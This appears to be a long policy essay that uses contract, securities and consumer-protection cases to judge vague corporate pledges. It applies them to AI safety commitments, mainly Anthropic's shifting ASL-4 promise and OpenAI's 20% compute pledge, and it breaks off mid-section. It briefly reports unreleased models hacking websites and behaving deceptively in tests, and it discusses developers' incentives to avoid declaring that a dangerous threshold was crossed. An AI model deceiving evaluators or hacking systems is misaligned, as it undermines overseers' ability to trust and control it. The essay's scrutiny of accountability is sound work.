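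The clause in *Shareholder Representative Services LLC v. Alexion Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (Zurn, 2024) was outward-facing. Alexion had bought a smaller company for its antibody drug and owed up to $800 million more if the drug reached eight milestones. In April 2020, Alexion moved a large part of the drug's funding to other projects to meet a public goal of launching ten products by 2023. AstraZeneca bought Alexion in 2021, promising $500 million in recurring savings and other gains from the merger. Alexion ended the drug project that December, citing trial data, though two experts, one from AstraZeneca, had seen no safety concern in the data. Judge Zurn held that ending the project breached the promise of effort. Goodwin Procter's *Delaware Court Awards More Than $180 Million* reports the damages awarded in June 2025.

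A promise to try can be harder to keep when the effort is measured against the company's own favourite projects. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, which made surgical robots, in 2019 for $3.4 billion, plus up to $2.35 billion if the robots met certain milestones. It promised to give the robots the effort it usually gave its own "priority" devices. In *Johnson & Johnson v. Fortis Advisors LLC* (LeGrow, 2026), the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a comparison with Velys, the company's orthopaedic robot, whose team had worked to aggressive timelines with cash bonuses for quick regulatory clearance.

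Things went very differently for Auris's main robot, iPlatform. Within days of buying Auris, Johnson & Johnson made iPlatform compete with an in-house robot called Verb, and the contest took more than 80 Auris staff away from their planned work. iPlatform won, and the company then moved more than 200 Verb employees onto the iPlatform team. Within a year, every engineer from the original clinical engineering group had left. The company later stopped offering bonuses for the milestones in the contract. The final judgment, which also covered a fraud claim, was about $811 million, according to Selendy Gay (2026), the law firm that represented Auris's former shareholders.

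Some parties also failed to take obvious steps. Falstaff passed up the Guinness-Harp offer, and the condominium developer never completed its application. Ratnayake describes a similar Canadian case in which a company buying a care home had promised "commercially reasonable best efforts" to obtain official approval. Its only explanation for a delay was that its lawyer was to blame, and the appeal court did not consider that good enough. A missed step is easier to judge than a budget because nobody has to work out what the right total would have been.

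### A growing company that promises to invest in safety research

Suppose a developer called Rowan pledges to "invest in safety research" without naming an amount. That year it spends $1 billion on research, including $50 million on safety. Two years later its research budget has grown to $4 billion.

| Safety spending after two years | Share of research budget (5% at the time of the pledge) | Has Rowan kept the pledge? |
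|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 0.25% | Clearly not |
| $50 million | 1.25% | Arguable, but a weak case |
| $100 million | 2.5% | Arguable, and a fairly strong case |
| $200 million | 5% | Clearly yes |

Rowan has cut safety spending by four-fifths, to $10 million, almost as deep a cut as Falstaff made to Ballantine's advertising. Falstaff could cite its recent near-insolvency. Rowan may be losing money too, but it cannot claim to lack money for safety while it quadruples the rest of its research. It would need an unusual excuse, such as a large one-time equipment purchase that inflated the first year's figure.

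At $200 million, spending on safety has kept pace with other spending, and it is hard to read the word "invest" as requiring more. To argue that the pledge was broken, a critic would have to show that much of the money was going to something other than safety research, such as ordinary product maintenance.

The case in which safety spending stays at $50 million is the hardest to judge. In Rowan's favour, it has cut nothing and never promised growth. Falstaff had promised to "maintain" a high volume, which gave the judges a baseline that Rowan's pledge lacks. Much of Rowan's new spending may also be going to computing power for training larger models, and safety work might not need to grow in proportion. But if salaries have risen, the same $50 million now buys less work. Rowan is also spending far more on making its models powerful, which presumably increases the need for the research it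 promised. Flat spending therefore looks like a shortfall, but a critic would need further evidence to call it a breach.

Doubling the budget to $100 million is investing in any ordinary sense. The falling share would matter more if Rowan had also called safety a priority, because people could then compare how it treats safety with how it treats its other priorities. Even then, the argument would be weaker than the one against Johnson & Johnson, whose contract explicitly included that comparison.

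Other evidence could change the answer in the two middle cases. If Rowan spends $100 million but its managers keep refusing computing time for safety experiments that are ready to run, while chips stand idle, that would suggest it isn't really trying. If it spends $50 million because it could fill only ten of the forty well-paid safety jobs it advertised, it has a good defence. Rowan may also consider its own interests, including the risk of falling behind competitors. A record that its managers seriously considered a larger safety budget, with their reasons for rejecting it, would help its case. If nobody had raised the question, Rowan would look more like Falstaff.

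Comparing a company's effort with its peers' effort works badly if they are all neglecting the same pledge. If all sixteen White House signatories let safety research dwindle, each could say it was doing as much as the other fifteen. Comparing a company's effort with its own past effort and with the effort it puts into its favourite projects avoids this problem.

### What outsiders cannot see

Applying these tests requires knowing the figures. In the Johnson & Johnson case, the parties produced over 1.5 million documents and questioned witnesses under oath for 78 days before the trial, at which 32 witnesses gave evidence. An outsider judging Rowan has only its announcements, its published papers and whatever former employees choose to say, and would probably never hear about a change to the bonus scheme. This might suggest that no outsider can fairly accuse a company of breaking an effort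 pledge.

Outsiders mostly can't distinguish between moderate levels of effort. They can't tell $50 million of safety spending from $100 million by counting papers, and shouldn't claim to, though later attempts to measure developers' work may help. Severe neglect is easier to spot. People in the beer trade could see that Falstaff had closed a depot and cut its advertising without looking at its accounts. Research budgets are less visible than advertising, but if a company publishes no safety research for two years, advertises no safety jobs and can't name anyone in charge of the work, outsiders have good reason to suspect that it has stopped trying.

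Rowan could answer that suspicion by publishing its safety spending and its total research spending. *Bloor* helps outsiders more here than the rules on delay do, because Judge Friendly made Falstaff justify itself once Bloor had shown that Falstaff was indifferent. Critics could likewise point first to visible signs of neglect and then expect the company to explain them. Keeping the budget private would not be enough evidence of neglect, since the company may be spending a great deal on safety.

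## When a vague pledge can be deceptive in law

A public pledge that is not a binding contract can still mislead customers or investors. In the United States, people can challenge a misleading pledge under fraud, securities or consumer protection law, and vague wording usually helps the company under all three. By contrast, under European Union rules that have applied since September 2026, a company's promise about its future effect on the environment can be unlawful because it is vague.

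### Promises the company never meant to keep

Anyone who makes a promise implies that they intend to keep it. If they don't, they have made a false statement about their own mind, and American courts can treat it as fraud even though the promise was about the future. Lord Bowen, an English judge whom the legal scholars Ayres and Klass quote, wrote in an early case that a man's state of mind is "as much a fact as the state of his digestion".

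Lawyers call making a promise without intending to keep it promissory fraud. It does not depend on a deadline, because the promise is false on the day the company makes it. Proving what the company intended that day is hard, and a broken promise is not enough. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court (1958) held that a plaintiff cannot show an intention not to perform "merely by nonperformance". According to Klass and Ayres (2004) in *Promissory Fraud Without Breach*, this is because someone who meant to perform may have changed her mind later. For example, a developer that sincerely pledged a watermark in 2023, then lost interest and cancelled the project in 2025, would have abandoned its pledge without having lied when it made it. In California, a plaintiff whose only evidence is that the defendant did not keep an oral promise "will never reach a jury", according to a 1996 decision quoted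 in California Business Lawyer's *California Jury Instruction CACI 1902 False Promise*.

A company's later conduct is still some evidence of what it intended when it made the pledge. Alexi's *What is the evidentiary value of a defendant's failure* quotes a 1991 California ruling that failing to act on a pledge immediately has "some evidentiary value", since plaintiffs rarely have direct evidence of intent. Plaintiffs can also strengthen their case by showing that the promisor never had the means to keep the promise and had no reasonable expectation of getting them, as Morris James' *Court Of Chancery Explains Promissory Fraud* notes in its account of a Delaware case. Against an AI company, the best evidence would probably be internal, such as a budget from the week of the announcement with no money for the promised work.

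A vague promise is also harder to make insincerely. A developer that promises to "advance safety research" while planning to fund one small project does intend to do something that fits those words. If it had promised to hire fifty safety researchers with the same plan, it would have been lying. Some courts have gone further. *Sec 299 Promise Not Treated As Fraud*, part of an old legal treatise reproduced by Chest of Books, describes a shopkeeper who promised a wholesaler that he would stay in business and keep up his trade. This was not fraud even if he never meant it, because the promise was "both future and indefinite". That goes against the general rule, but most open-ended safety pledges would fit the description.

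### Statements too vague to rely on

American securities law forbids companies to mislead investors about anything that would matter to a reasonable investor. Courts call statements "puffery" when they are so general that no reasonable person would rely on them. Puffery cannot support a fraud claim, even if the company's conduct makes it look absurd.

In *Singh v. Cigna Corp* (Cabranes, 2019), a federal appeals court in New York applied this doctrine in favour of the insurer Cigna. In 2012 Cigna paid $3.8 billion for HealthSpring, which sold insurance under Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for older people. Cigna then told investors that it had "established policies and procedures" to comply with the rules and expected "to continue to allocate significant resources" to compliance. It also published a code of ethics about acting with integrity. From April 2014 to December 2015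 the regulator sent Cigna more than 75 notices of violations. In January 2016 it concluded that Cigna had "substantially failed to comply" and stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. Cigna's share price fell from about $140 to $136 in four days, and shareholders sued.

The investors who sued Cigna lost without a trial. Judge Cabranes called the company's code of ethics "a textbook example" of puffery and held that reasonable investors would not rely on the other statements either. Cigna had accompanied those statements with warnings that the rules were complicated and kept changing, which suggested caution more than confidence. The judge contrasted this with an earlier case in which Jinkosolar, a company with factories in China, had told investors that it had installed pollution-control equipment and kept environmental teams on duty 24 hours a day. Investors could sue over those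 statements because they were detailed enough to rely on.

Cigna's sentence about "significant resources" closely resembles the Seoul signatories' promise to assign "sufficient resources" to their commitments. An investor who sued an AI company over that promise would probably lose too. The law firm Dorsey (2019) observed that the court had in effect given companies guidance on how to describe their compliance policies. This is unfortunate for anyone who wants clearer safety pledges, because a company that describes its safety work in detail takes on more legal risk than one that only says it cares about safety.

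The protection has limits. Three months later, the jewellery company Signet argued that *Cigna* protected everything in its code of conduct. Chief Judge McMahon disagreed in *In re Signet Jewelers Ltd. Sec. Litig.* (2019). Signet had told the public that it based employment decisions "solely" on merit, disciplined offenders and let staff report concerns anonymously. Its shareholders alleged that managers had made promotions depend on sex and retaliated against women who used the anonymous hotline. The judge let that part of the case continue because the statements were "directly at odds with" the alleged conduct, though she had already dismissed claims about vaguer statements on employee relations and customer trust. By the same reasoning, an AI developer would be open to a similar claim if it told investors that it tested every new model for dangerous abilities and then released several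 without testing them.

The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 gives companies a separate protection for statements about the future, including management's plans and objectives as well as financial forecasts. An investor who sues over such a statement generally loses if the company identified it as forward-looking and gave meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without warnings, the investor has to prove that the company actually knew the statement was false.

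The Act's protection for forecasts weakens one excuse for leaving out a date. A company with listed shares could say that it plans to publish a testing method by June 2027, and warn that it may delay if publication would help attackers. If it missed the date, investors would find it very hard to sue over the forecast. The Act does not protect false statements about the present, such as how many people already work on safety. It also applies only to private lawsuits, so the government can still act, and it excludes statements made in a company's first sale of shares to the public.

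### Deceptive practices and the FTC

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. Under its long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably about something likely to affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

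Puffery is a defence here too, so a company probably isn't liable for saying "we care about safety". But some open-ended pledges also describe the present. Someone who reads "we invest in safety research" on a chatbot's sign-up page will assume the research is ongoing. If the company ended it a year ago, the statement is false, even without a deadline. A company that quietly abandons such a pledge therefore takes a legal risk each time it repeats it.

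It is less clear that such a sentence would affect anyone's choice of product. A parent choosing a chatbot for a child might care about the maker's research on child safety, but few customers choose a chatbot because its maker studies interpretability.

On 14 October 2026 the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a type of subpoena. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) cites a source who said each demand is more than 50 pages long and asks for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy policies. The demands followed several incidents in which unreleased models hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an FTC spokesperson confirmed the agency was gathering information on possible consumer protection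 violations but would not comment further.

Twelve days later, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and sent similar demands to people at other AI companies (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). Anthropic, which was pitching its first public share offering to investors that day, said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes to the design of its models.

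None of these reports indicates that the FTC is investigating undated safety pledges. The request for marketing materials could cover some of these pledges if a company used them to sell products, but that is a guess. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC investigates possible ChatGPT harms* describes an earlier demand in which the FTC asked OpenAI for its public statements about its products' capabilities and risks.

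State lawsuits have also focused on products. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and exposed vulnerable users to harmful conversations (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Arkansas's attorney general alleges that OpenAI hid the chatbot's safety risks, and wants $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). These are still allegations. If the states win, they will have shown that a company can be liable for what it tells users about an existing product, which is very different from being liable for a slow research programme.

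### The European rule on future environmental claims

A company that advertises itself as "carbon neutral by 2030" benefits from the promise years before anyone can check whether the company kept it. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/825* addresses such claims by amending an older law on unfair commercial practices. Member states have had to apply the new rules since 27 September 2026.

Under the directive, a claim about future environmental performance is misleading without "clear, objective, publicly available and verifiable commitments". The company must set these out in a detailed and realistic plan that includes "measurable and time-bound targets" and supporting elements such as allocated resources. An independent expert must check the plan regularly, and the company must make the findings available to consumers. Authorities judge each claim individually, and a claim counts as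 misleading only if it is also likely to affect consumers' decisions.

The same directive bans generic claims such as "climate-friendly packaging" unless the company can demonstrate officially recognised environmental performance. A company can avoid the ban by being specific, such as by stating on the packaging that all the energy used to make it came from renewable sources. After *Cigna*, an American company has an incentive to stay vague.

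Valk (2026) writes in *EU tightens rules on forward-looking environmental claims* that the rule on future claims can cover an "About us" page if it addresses consumers, but not mandatory reports or communications to investors. The directive does not specify what qualifications the independent expert needs. The European Commission has suggested checks every year or two, but its guidance is not binding. Valk thinks a fairly light review by an auditor might be enough, which would make the rule much weaker than it sounds.

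Vague climate promises could be unlawful even under the older law. In March 2024 the District Court of Amsterdam (2024) ruled on 19 past statements by the airline KLM, after the campaign group Fossielvrij sued. It found 15 misleading, by TravMagazine's count. One was a poster of a child on a swing that invited travellers to join KLM in creating "a more sustainable future". KLM argued that its campaign expressed an ambition, and that the company had repeatedly admitted flying today is far from sustainable. The judges replied that the advertising did not explain the environmental benefit or how flying with KLM would contribute to it. Further details on KLM's website did not fix this.

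KLM had also advertised its commitment to the goals of the Paris climate agreement. The court took this to mean that KLM had matched its own targets to those goals and could reach them, but the advertisement contained nothing concrete or measurable to support that. But the court found a chart of KLM's past emissions with an ambition for 2030 lawful, because Fossielvrij had not adequately explained what was wrong with it. KLM had already stopped using the advertisements and did not have to publish corrections. It may still talk about its ambitions, provided it does so "honestly and concretely".

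Both Cigna and KLM used general language and admitted difficulties, but only Cigna avoided liability. Judges expect investors to discount corporate slogans, whereas the Amsterdam court considered the impression an ordinary traveller would form. The burden of proof also differed. Dutch law required KLM to prove that its information was correct, while Cigna's shareholders had to present a plausible case before they could demand the company's internal documents.

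### Whether the environmental rule would suit safety pledges

The new rule does not cover promises about AI safety research. The older EU law already prohibits misleading consumers about a product's risks or the results of tests on it, but that hardly reaches research a company has yet to do. Extending the rule on future claims to safety would have quite different effects on different statements. Suppose Rowan, the invented developer that promised to invest in safety research, put these three on its website:

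| Rowan's statement | American law on deception | A safety version of the EU rule |
|---|---|---|
| "We are committed to investing in safety research" | Probably puffery, unless the research has stopped | Misleading without a public plan, dated targets and outside checks |
| "Forty people here work on safety research" | Deceptive if the number is false and matters to the audience | Outside the rule, because it concerns the present |
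| "We will publish our testing method by June 2027" | Hard to challenge if Rowan means it | Acceptable if a realistic, independently checked plan supports it |

The first statement would change most, because Rowan would have to publish a budget and a schedule or stop using the statement to attract customers. That seems fair, since customers cannot check Rowan's research, just as passengers cannot check an airline's plans for 2050. The rule targets claims made without a proper plan, so Rowan would not automatically violate it by missing a date after an honest attempt.

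Progress on safety would be harder to measure than progress on climate claims. An airline can count tonnes of carbon dioxide, and auditors have experience checking the figures. Safety research has no comparable unit. An auditor could confirm that Rowan spent $100 million on it, but could not easily tell whether the models had become safer. The requirements on resources and outside checking would therefore suit effort pledges better than the requirement for measurable targets would. Measurable targets would suit result pledges, such as a promise to build a watermarking tool.

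A consumer protection rule would also miss many of the most important pledges. Companies made the White House and Seoul commitments to governments and the public, and few people choose a chatbot because its maker signed them. A rule like the EU's would not apply to a pledge that did not affect what customers bought, even if the pledge was meant to protect many people.

Companies could also respond by promising less. The EU rule applies only to companies that make claims, so an airline that says nothing about the climate needs no plan. An AI developer could likewise avoid such a rule by deleting its safety pledges, although some AI laws now require developers to publish safety frameworks even if they have made no pledges.

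## Pledges to define stricter safety levels before they are needed

A developer that cannot predict when its models will become dangerous can still promise to prepare before they do. Anthropic made the best documented promise of this kind in September 2023, when it committed to defining the fourth level of its safety policy before its models reached the third. It withdrew the promise in March 2025 and, less than two months later, released its first model under third-level safeguards. Whether Anthropic broke the promise depends on what "define" meant and when the definition was due.

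### What Anthropic promised

Anthropic (2023) loosely modelled its AI Safety Levels (ASLs) on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered models that existed at the time, such as Claude 2. ASL-3 covered models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to copy themselves without human help. Unlike the highest biosafety levels, which apply to germs that already exist, ASL-4 was meant for models that nobody had yet built. Anthropic expected that any detailed definition of ASL-4 it wrote in 2023 would soon be out of date.

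It therefore made "iterative commitments", promising in the short version to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3" and in a fuller version to "define ASL-4 evaluations before we first train ASL-3 models". The list of ASL-3 measures also called for "a definition of ASL-4 capabilities along with warning sign evaluation protocols". A warning sign evaluation is a test designed to trigger slightly before a model becomes dangerous, so the company has time to stop.

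Anthropic intended to always have rules for its next model without having to write rules for every future one. Defining a level early would also give the company time to build the safeguards. In the same document, Anthropic guessed that ASL-4 security would need new research and "multiple years of advance planning".

### How the promise changed

Anthropic rewrote the policy several times, and each rewrite changed what it owed:

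| Policy effective from | What Anthropic promised about ASL-4 | When it had to act |
|---|---|---|
| 19 September 2023 | Define the dangerous capabilities and the tests that would warn of them | Before continuing to train a model that had triggered the ASL-3 tests |
| 15 October 2024 | Add capability thresholds to the policy and check models against them | Before deploying a model that had passed an ASL-3 threshold |
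| 31 March 2025 | Describe the safeguards for each threshold | As soon as feasible, and at the latest before training or deploying a model that reached the threshold |
| 24 February 2026 | Nothing specific to ASL-4 | No trigger |

In October 2024, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) redefined an ASL as only a set of safeguards and used "capability threshold" for an ability that makes stronger safeguards necessary. The word "level" had previously covered both. The new promise about ASL-4 covered thresholds but did not include writing tests in advance. Its deadline also moved from training to deployment, which comes later.

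The March 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) added the thresholds. In the changelog on the last page, Anthropic said it had "decided not to maintain" its commitment to define the next level's evaluations by the time it developed models at the level below. The reason it gave was that thresholds "do not naturally come grouped in discrete levels". It said it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards.

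This explanation has some merit. A model could become very good at AI research but remain of little use to a weapons maker, and the two dangers call for different safeguards. But Anthropic could have dropped the numbered levels and still promised to write tests for the next threshold in each field well in advance. The new wording allowed it to describe the safeguards just before it needed them if it had not found it feasible to do so earlier. That is hard to reconcile with its expectation in 2023 that the security work would take years.

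### The dispute over Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards because its tests suggested that the model might help novices make biological weapons. The journalist Garrison Lovely argued the same day, in Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, that the company "may have abandoned one of its earliest promises". He wrote that Anthropic had reached ASL-3 but its policy still did not define ASL-4.

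An Anthropic spokesperson told Lovely that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. After the article appeared, the company added that its current policy defined capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely added this to the article but replied that the 2023 promise had also covered warning sign evaluations, which he could not find in the policy.

Mikhail Samin, another critic, made a similar accusation online and said Anthropic's commitments could not be trusted when they conflicted with its commercial interests. An Anthropic employee replied that the policy clearly specified the ASL-4 thresholds and that the company had tested Claude Opus 4 against them. Samin then apologised and withdrew the claim that ASL-4 was undefined, saying he recalled the original promise as covering thresholds and not safeguards.

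The employee's reply named two thresholds for ASL-4, CBRN-4 and AI R&D-4, but only the first was correct. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force at the time, required ASL-3 security for AI R&D-4 and did not require ASL-4 security until AI R&D-5. Outsiders had little chance of using these labels to check the promise if even an employee could confuse them.

### What "define" required

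The 2023 policy itself offers a standard for judging whether Anthropic had defined ASL-4, because it defined ASL-3 in some detail:

| Part of the definition | ASL-3 in September 2023 | ASL-4 in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | Greatly increased risk of misuse; early signs of self-replication | Substantial help for a state's weapons programme; dramatic acceleration of AI progress |
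| Tests | Five sample tasks with pass marks for self-replication; biological tests still in development | An early checkpoint for AI research; none listed for weapons |
| Safeguards | Lists of security and deployment measures | One security goal; the rest left to "a future update" |

Anthropic was right about capabilities. CBRN-4 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) concerns help for a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. The March 2025 policy describes this as enabling a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists to approach the abilities of a world-class, state-backed bioweapons team. AI R&D-5 is even more exact, since it requires two years of normal AI progress in a single year. These definitions are about as precise as those for ASL-3 were.

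Lovely was mostly right about tests. In 2023 Anthropic listed sample tasks for self-replication, such as building a simple computer worm that spreads to undefended machines. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks counted as a warning sign. The 2025 policy has nothing as concrete for ASL-4. It says Anthropic can rule out both AI research thresholds if a model cannot do a wide range of software tasks that take an expert two to eight hours. That works as a warning sign for AI R&D-5, but the entry for weapons has no equivalent.

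Anthropic must have had some tests for the weapons threshold, because it announced that it had "ruled out that Claude Opus 4 needs the ASL-4 Standard". But unpublished tests would not have satisfied its 2023 promise to define higher levels by updating the public document. In its defence, Anthropic had not published its biological tests for ASL-3 in 2023 either, and there are good reasons not to reveal exactly which weapons questions a model can answer. But it could have described the kind of test and the pass mark without publishing the questions.

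The safeguards are the hardest part to settle. In a footnote to its 2023 policy, Anthropic wrote that an ASL refers primarily to "a specific set of safety measures", which suggests that defining ASL-4 meant listing its measures. Anthropic also said it was defining ASL-3 "now", and the definition it gave included safeguards.

But each time Anthropic spelled out the promise in more detail, it mentioned only capabilities and tests. Under a separate rule, if a model came close to the next level too early, Anthropic had to pause training until it had defined that level and put its containment measures, which are mostly about security, in place. For ASL-4, this rule would have applied long after the first ASL-3 model. The rule makes most sense if Anthropic expected to leave the details of the safeguards until then.

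The narrower reading therefore seems better. Under that reading, Anthropic had to describe ASL-4 capabilities and the tests that would warn of them by the time it reached ASL-3, but it did not have to provide a full list of safeguards. By May 2025, it had published the capabilities but only part of the tests.

### When the promise fell due

"By the time we reach ASL-3" could refer to several moments. The earliest comes from the fuller promise, which required the ASL-4 tests before Anthropic continued training "beyond when ASL-3 evaluations are triggered". Lovely took the promise to be about releasing an ASL-3 model, but the text sets a stricter deadline, which is also harder to check because the public cannot see when a training run triggers the evaluations.

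A later possibility is the moment when Anthropic concluded that a model really had ASL-3 capabilities, which it had not done for Claude Opus 4. According to Obsolete, the company called its new safeguards a "precautionary and provisional action", taken because it could not clearly rule out the risks. It might therefore argue that it had not reached ASL-3. This would be a weak defence, because the 2023 tests were meant to trigger early, before anyone could be sure that a model was dangerous. From October 2024, the policy also required the company to treat a model as having crossed a threshold if it could not show otherwise.

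The last candidate date is the day Anthropic adopted the ASL-3 safeguards. It fits the later meaning of "ASL" as a set of safeguards, and it is the only one of the three that outsiders could determine without the company's help.

### Whether any promise was still in force

The promise to write the tests ended on 31 March 2025 at the latest. Anthropic's spokesperson pointed to the October 2024 revision, which had already narrowed the promise, but in the changelog, the original commitment remained in effect until March 2025.

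If Claude Opus 4 triggered the ASL-3 tests during training before 31 March, and Anthropic continued training without defining the ASL-4 tests, Anthropic broke its promise. If the model triggered them in April or May, the promise had already ended. The March policy states that all the company's current models needed only ASL-2 safeguards, but that statement may not have covered a model still in training.

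Anthropic kept the narrower promise it made in October 2024. It added the ASL-4 thresholds to the policy in March 2025 and checked Claude Opus 4 against them before releasing the model. Its promise, also made that March, to describe the ASL-4 safeguards was not yet due because the company had concluded that the model did not need them.

On the public evidence, Anthropic abandoned its promise to define the ASL-4 tests in advance, and the date it did so is known. It may also have breached that promise, but proving this would require the company's training records.

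Anthropic's formal amendment process makes little difference here. The spokesperson objected to the suggestion that the company could change the policy "at any time", because changes need approval from its board, in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The 2023 policy had a similar rule, so readers knew that the promise could change. Board approval makes a company less likely to drop a promise carelessly, but a dropped promise has still not been kept. The public also had to look closely to notice the change, because the version history on Anthropic's website listed the replacement commitment but not the one it had dropped. The dropped commitment appeared in the changelog and in a marked-up copy of the policy.

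### The end of escalating levels

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic stopped setting out a series of increasingly strict safeguards in version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It still uses "ASL" for the protections it already has. For more capable future models, it considers a specific list of controls "overly rigid" and instead describes the kind of argument a developer should make about the risk. For instance, a developer whose models could help experts create new biological weapons should make "a strong argument" that attackers will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing them.

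For such models, Anthropic itself plans to apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses. The one thing it had specified for ASL-4 was security against well-resourced states, which it now recommends to the whole industry but does not promise to adopt alone. It argues that if one careful developer stopped to build safeguards while others continued, the least careful would set the pace. It put its more concrete plans in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it says are "not hard commitments".

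Williams and Freund, of the research organisation GovAI, observe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the ASL-4 standards "were never clearly defined". The March 2025 promise to describe them therefore also ended unfulfilled, 29 months after Anthropic first promised to define the level. Williams and Freund still think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it won't follow. That is a reasonable defence of the rewrite, but people who relied on the earlier promises were relying on something Anthropic had not worked out how to deliver.

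The timing of both changes looks suspicious. Anthropic dropped the promise about tests shortly before it released a model under ASL-3. It dropped the ladder two weeks after reporting that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed AI R&D-4, the point at which a model could do a junior researcher's whole job. AI R&D-4 did not require ASL-4, but it was the next AI research threshold.

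An honest company would also tend to revise its pledges as its models approach a new safety level, because that is when it learns most about what the level should contain. The timing alone cannot show whether a company revised its pledge honestly, but it does show that a pledge triggered by an event is most likely to change just before people need it.

### What event triggers solve and what they leave open

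An event trigger based on capabilities ties the due date to the danger, so a developer doesn't have to forecast its own progress. If Anthropic had promised to define ASL-4 by January 2027, the definition would have come too late for a dangerous model in 2025, and far too early if progress had stalled for a decade.

A company can usually control such an event, but that is not always a loophole. If Anthropic had delayed training an ASL-3 model, it would have delayed both its duty to define ASL-4 and the need for a definition. The trigger in the White House watermarking commitment works much less well, because unmarked content keeps spreading while a company delays.

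The bigger weakness is that the company usually decides whether the event has happened. Anthropic runs the tests and interprets the results. Crossing a threshold could force it to build very costly safeguards or even pause, so the old policy gave it an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic gave this as one reason for its 2026 rewrite of the policy.

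Even an honest company may struggle to recognise when a model has reached a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic defined its main AI research threshold as the point where a model could compress two years of progress into one. In April it clarified that this meant doubling the speed of AI progress, not the productivity of researchers. By July it had decided that the threshold would not be met if AI tools greatly sped up research but other causes slowed it down, leaving the overall pace unchanged. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) states that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

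A promise to do something at fixed intervals is much easier to check. The 2023 policy also required Anthropic to test its models every three months, and in October 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late. Nobody could calculate a similar figure for the ASL-4 promise, which had no date. However, Anthropic found that the three-month interval encouraged rushed testing, and extended it to six months.

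A company has less control over whether a pledge takes effect when the trigger depends on others' actions. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic promises that if it is about to build a highly capable model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon do the same, it will delay development until it can make a strong safety argument. But the company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether these conditions hold, and outsiders will usually know even less.

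A better trigger would be a public event, with a notice period before it. Anthropic could have promised to publish its ASL-4 tests at least six months before releasing any model under ASL-3 safeguards. Anyone could then have checked the promise by comparing two public dates, and the company would have had some time to act on the tests. If it misjudged its own progress, it might have had to hold back a finished model. That is a real drawback, but the policy was largely meant to hold back unprepared models.

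A release trigger would miss models that a company uses only internally. The February 2026 policy covers some of these by requiring Anthropic to publish a discussion of an internal model within 30 days of determining that the model could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Outsiders can't tell when the 30 days start, because only Anthropic knows when it made the determination.

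## OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its computing power

OpenAI's best-known safety pledge has a number and an end date, unlike Anthropic's promise about ASL-4, which had a trigger but no date. Those details should make the pledge much easier to check, but ten months after OpenAI made it, people close to the research team at its centre could not say how much computing power the company owed the team that year.

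### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI made the pledge in *Introducing Superalignment*, a post of 5 July 2023 that announced a new research team led by Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. The team would work on superintelligence alignment, which means getting AI systems much smarter than people to do what people intend. OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is the capacity used to train, study and run AI models, and it comes mostly from specialised chips called GPUs.

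Leike said that "20% of compute is not a small amount", according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023). But OpenAI did not say what unit it was measuring compute in or whether it would report the figures.

### What the wording left open

The pledge is a share of the compute OpenAI had "secured to date" in July 2023, so the amount does not grow with the company. The meaning of "secured" is less clear. The South China Morning Post described the pledge as a share of the compute OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include capacity that a supplier had promised but not yet delivered. OpenAI got computing power through deals with Microsoft, so undelivered capacity might have been a large part of the total.

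OpenAI could have meant a fifth of its machines for four years, or a fifth of some fixed quantity of computing spread over the same period. If that fixed quantity were what all its machines could do in one year, the first reading would commit four times as much computing as the second.

OpenAI also did not say how it would spread the compute over time. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, an investigation for Fortune, Kahn (2024) quotes a person familiar with the team's work who said that nobody ever told the team how the compute would be divided. The team might have received 20% each year, 5% each year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

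OpenAI was also unclear about who would get the compute. The post opens by mentioning the new team and then dedicates the compute "to this effort", which most people took to mean the team. Further down, OpenAI calls the team its "chief basic research bet" but says it expects many teams to contribute.

Finally, someone has to decide which work counts toward the pledge. Its stated purpose was superintelligence alignment, and OpenAI described the team's work as additional to its existing work on the safety of products like ChatGPT and on risks such as misuse and bias. That suggests ordinary product safety does not count. But OpenAI expected other teams' contributions to range from developing new methods to "scaling them up to deployment", and a broad reading of that phrase could include a lot of engineering.

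### The arithmetic

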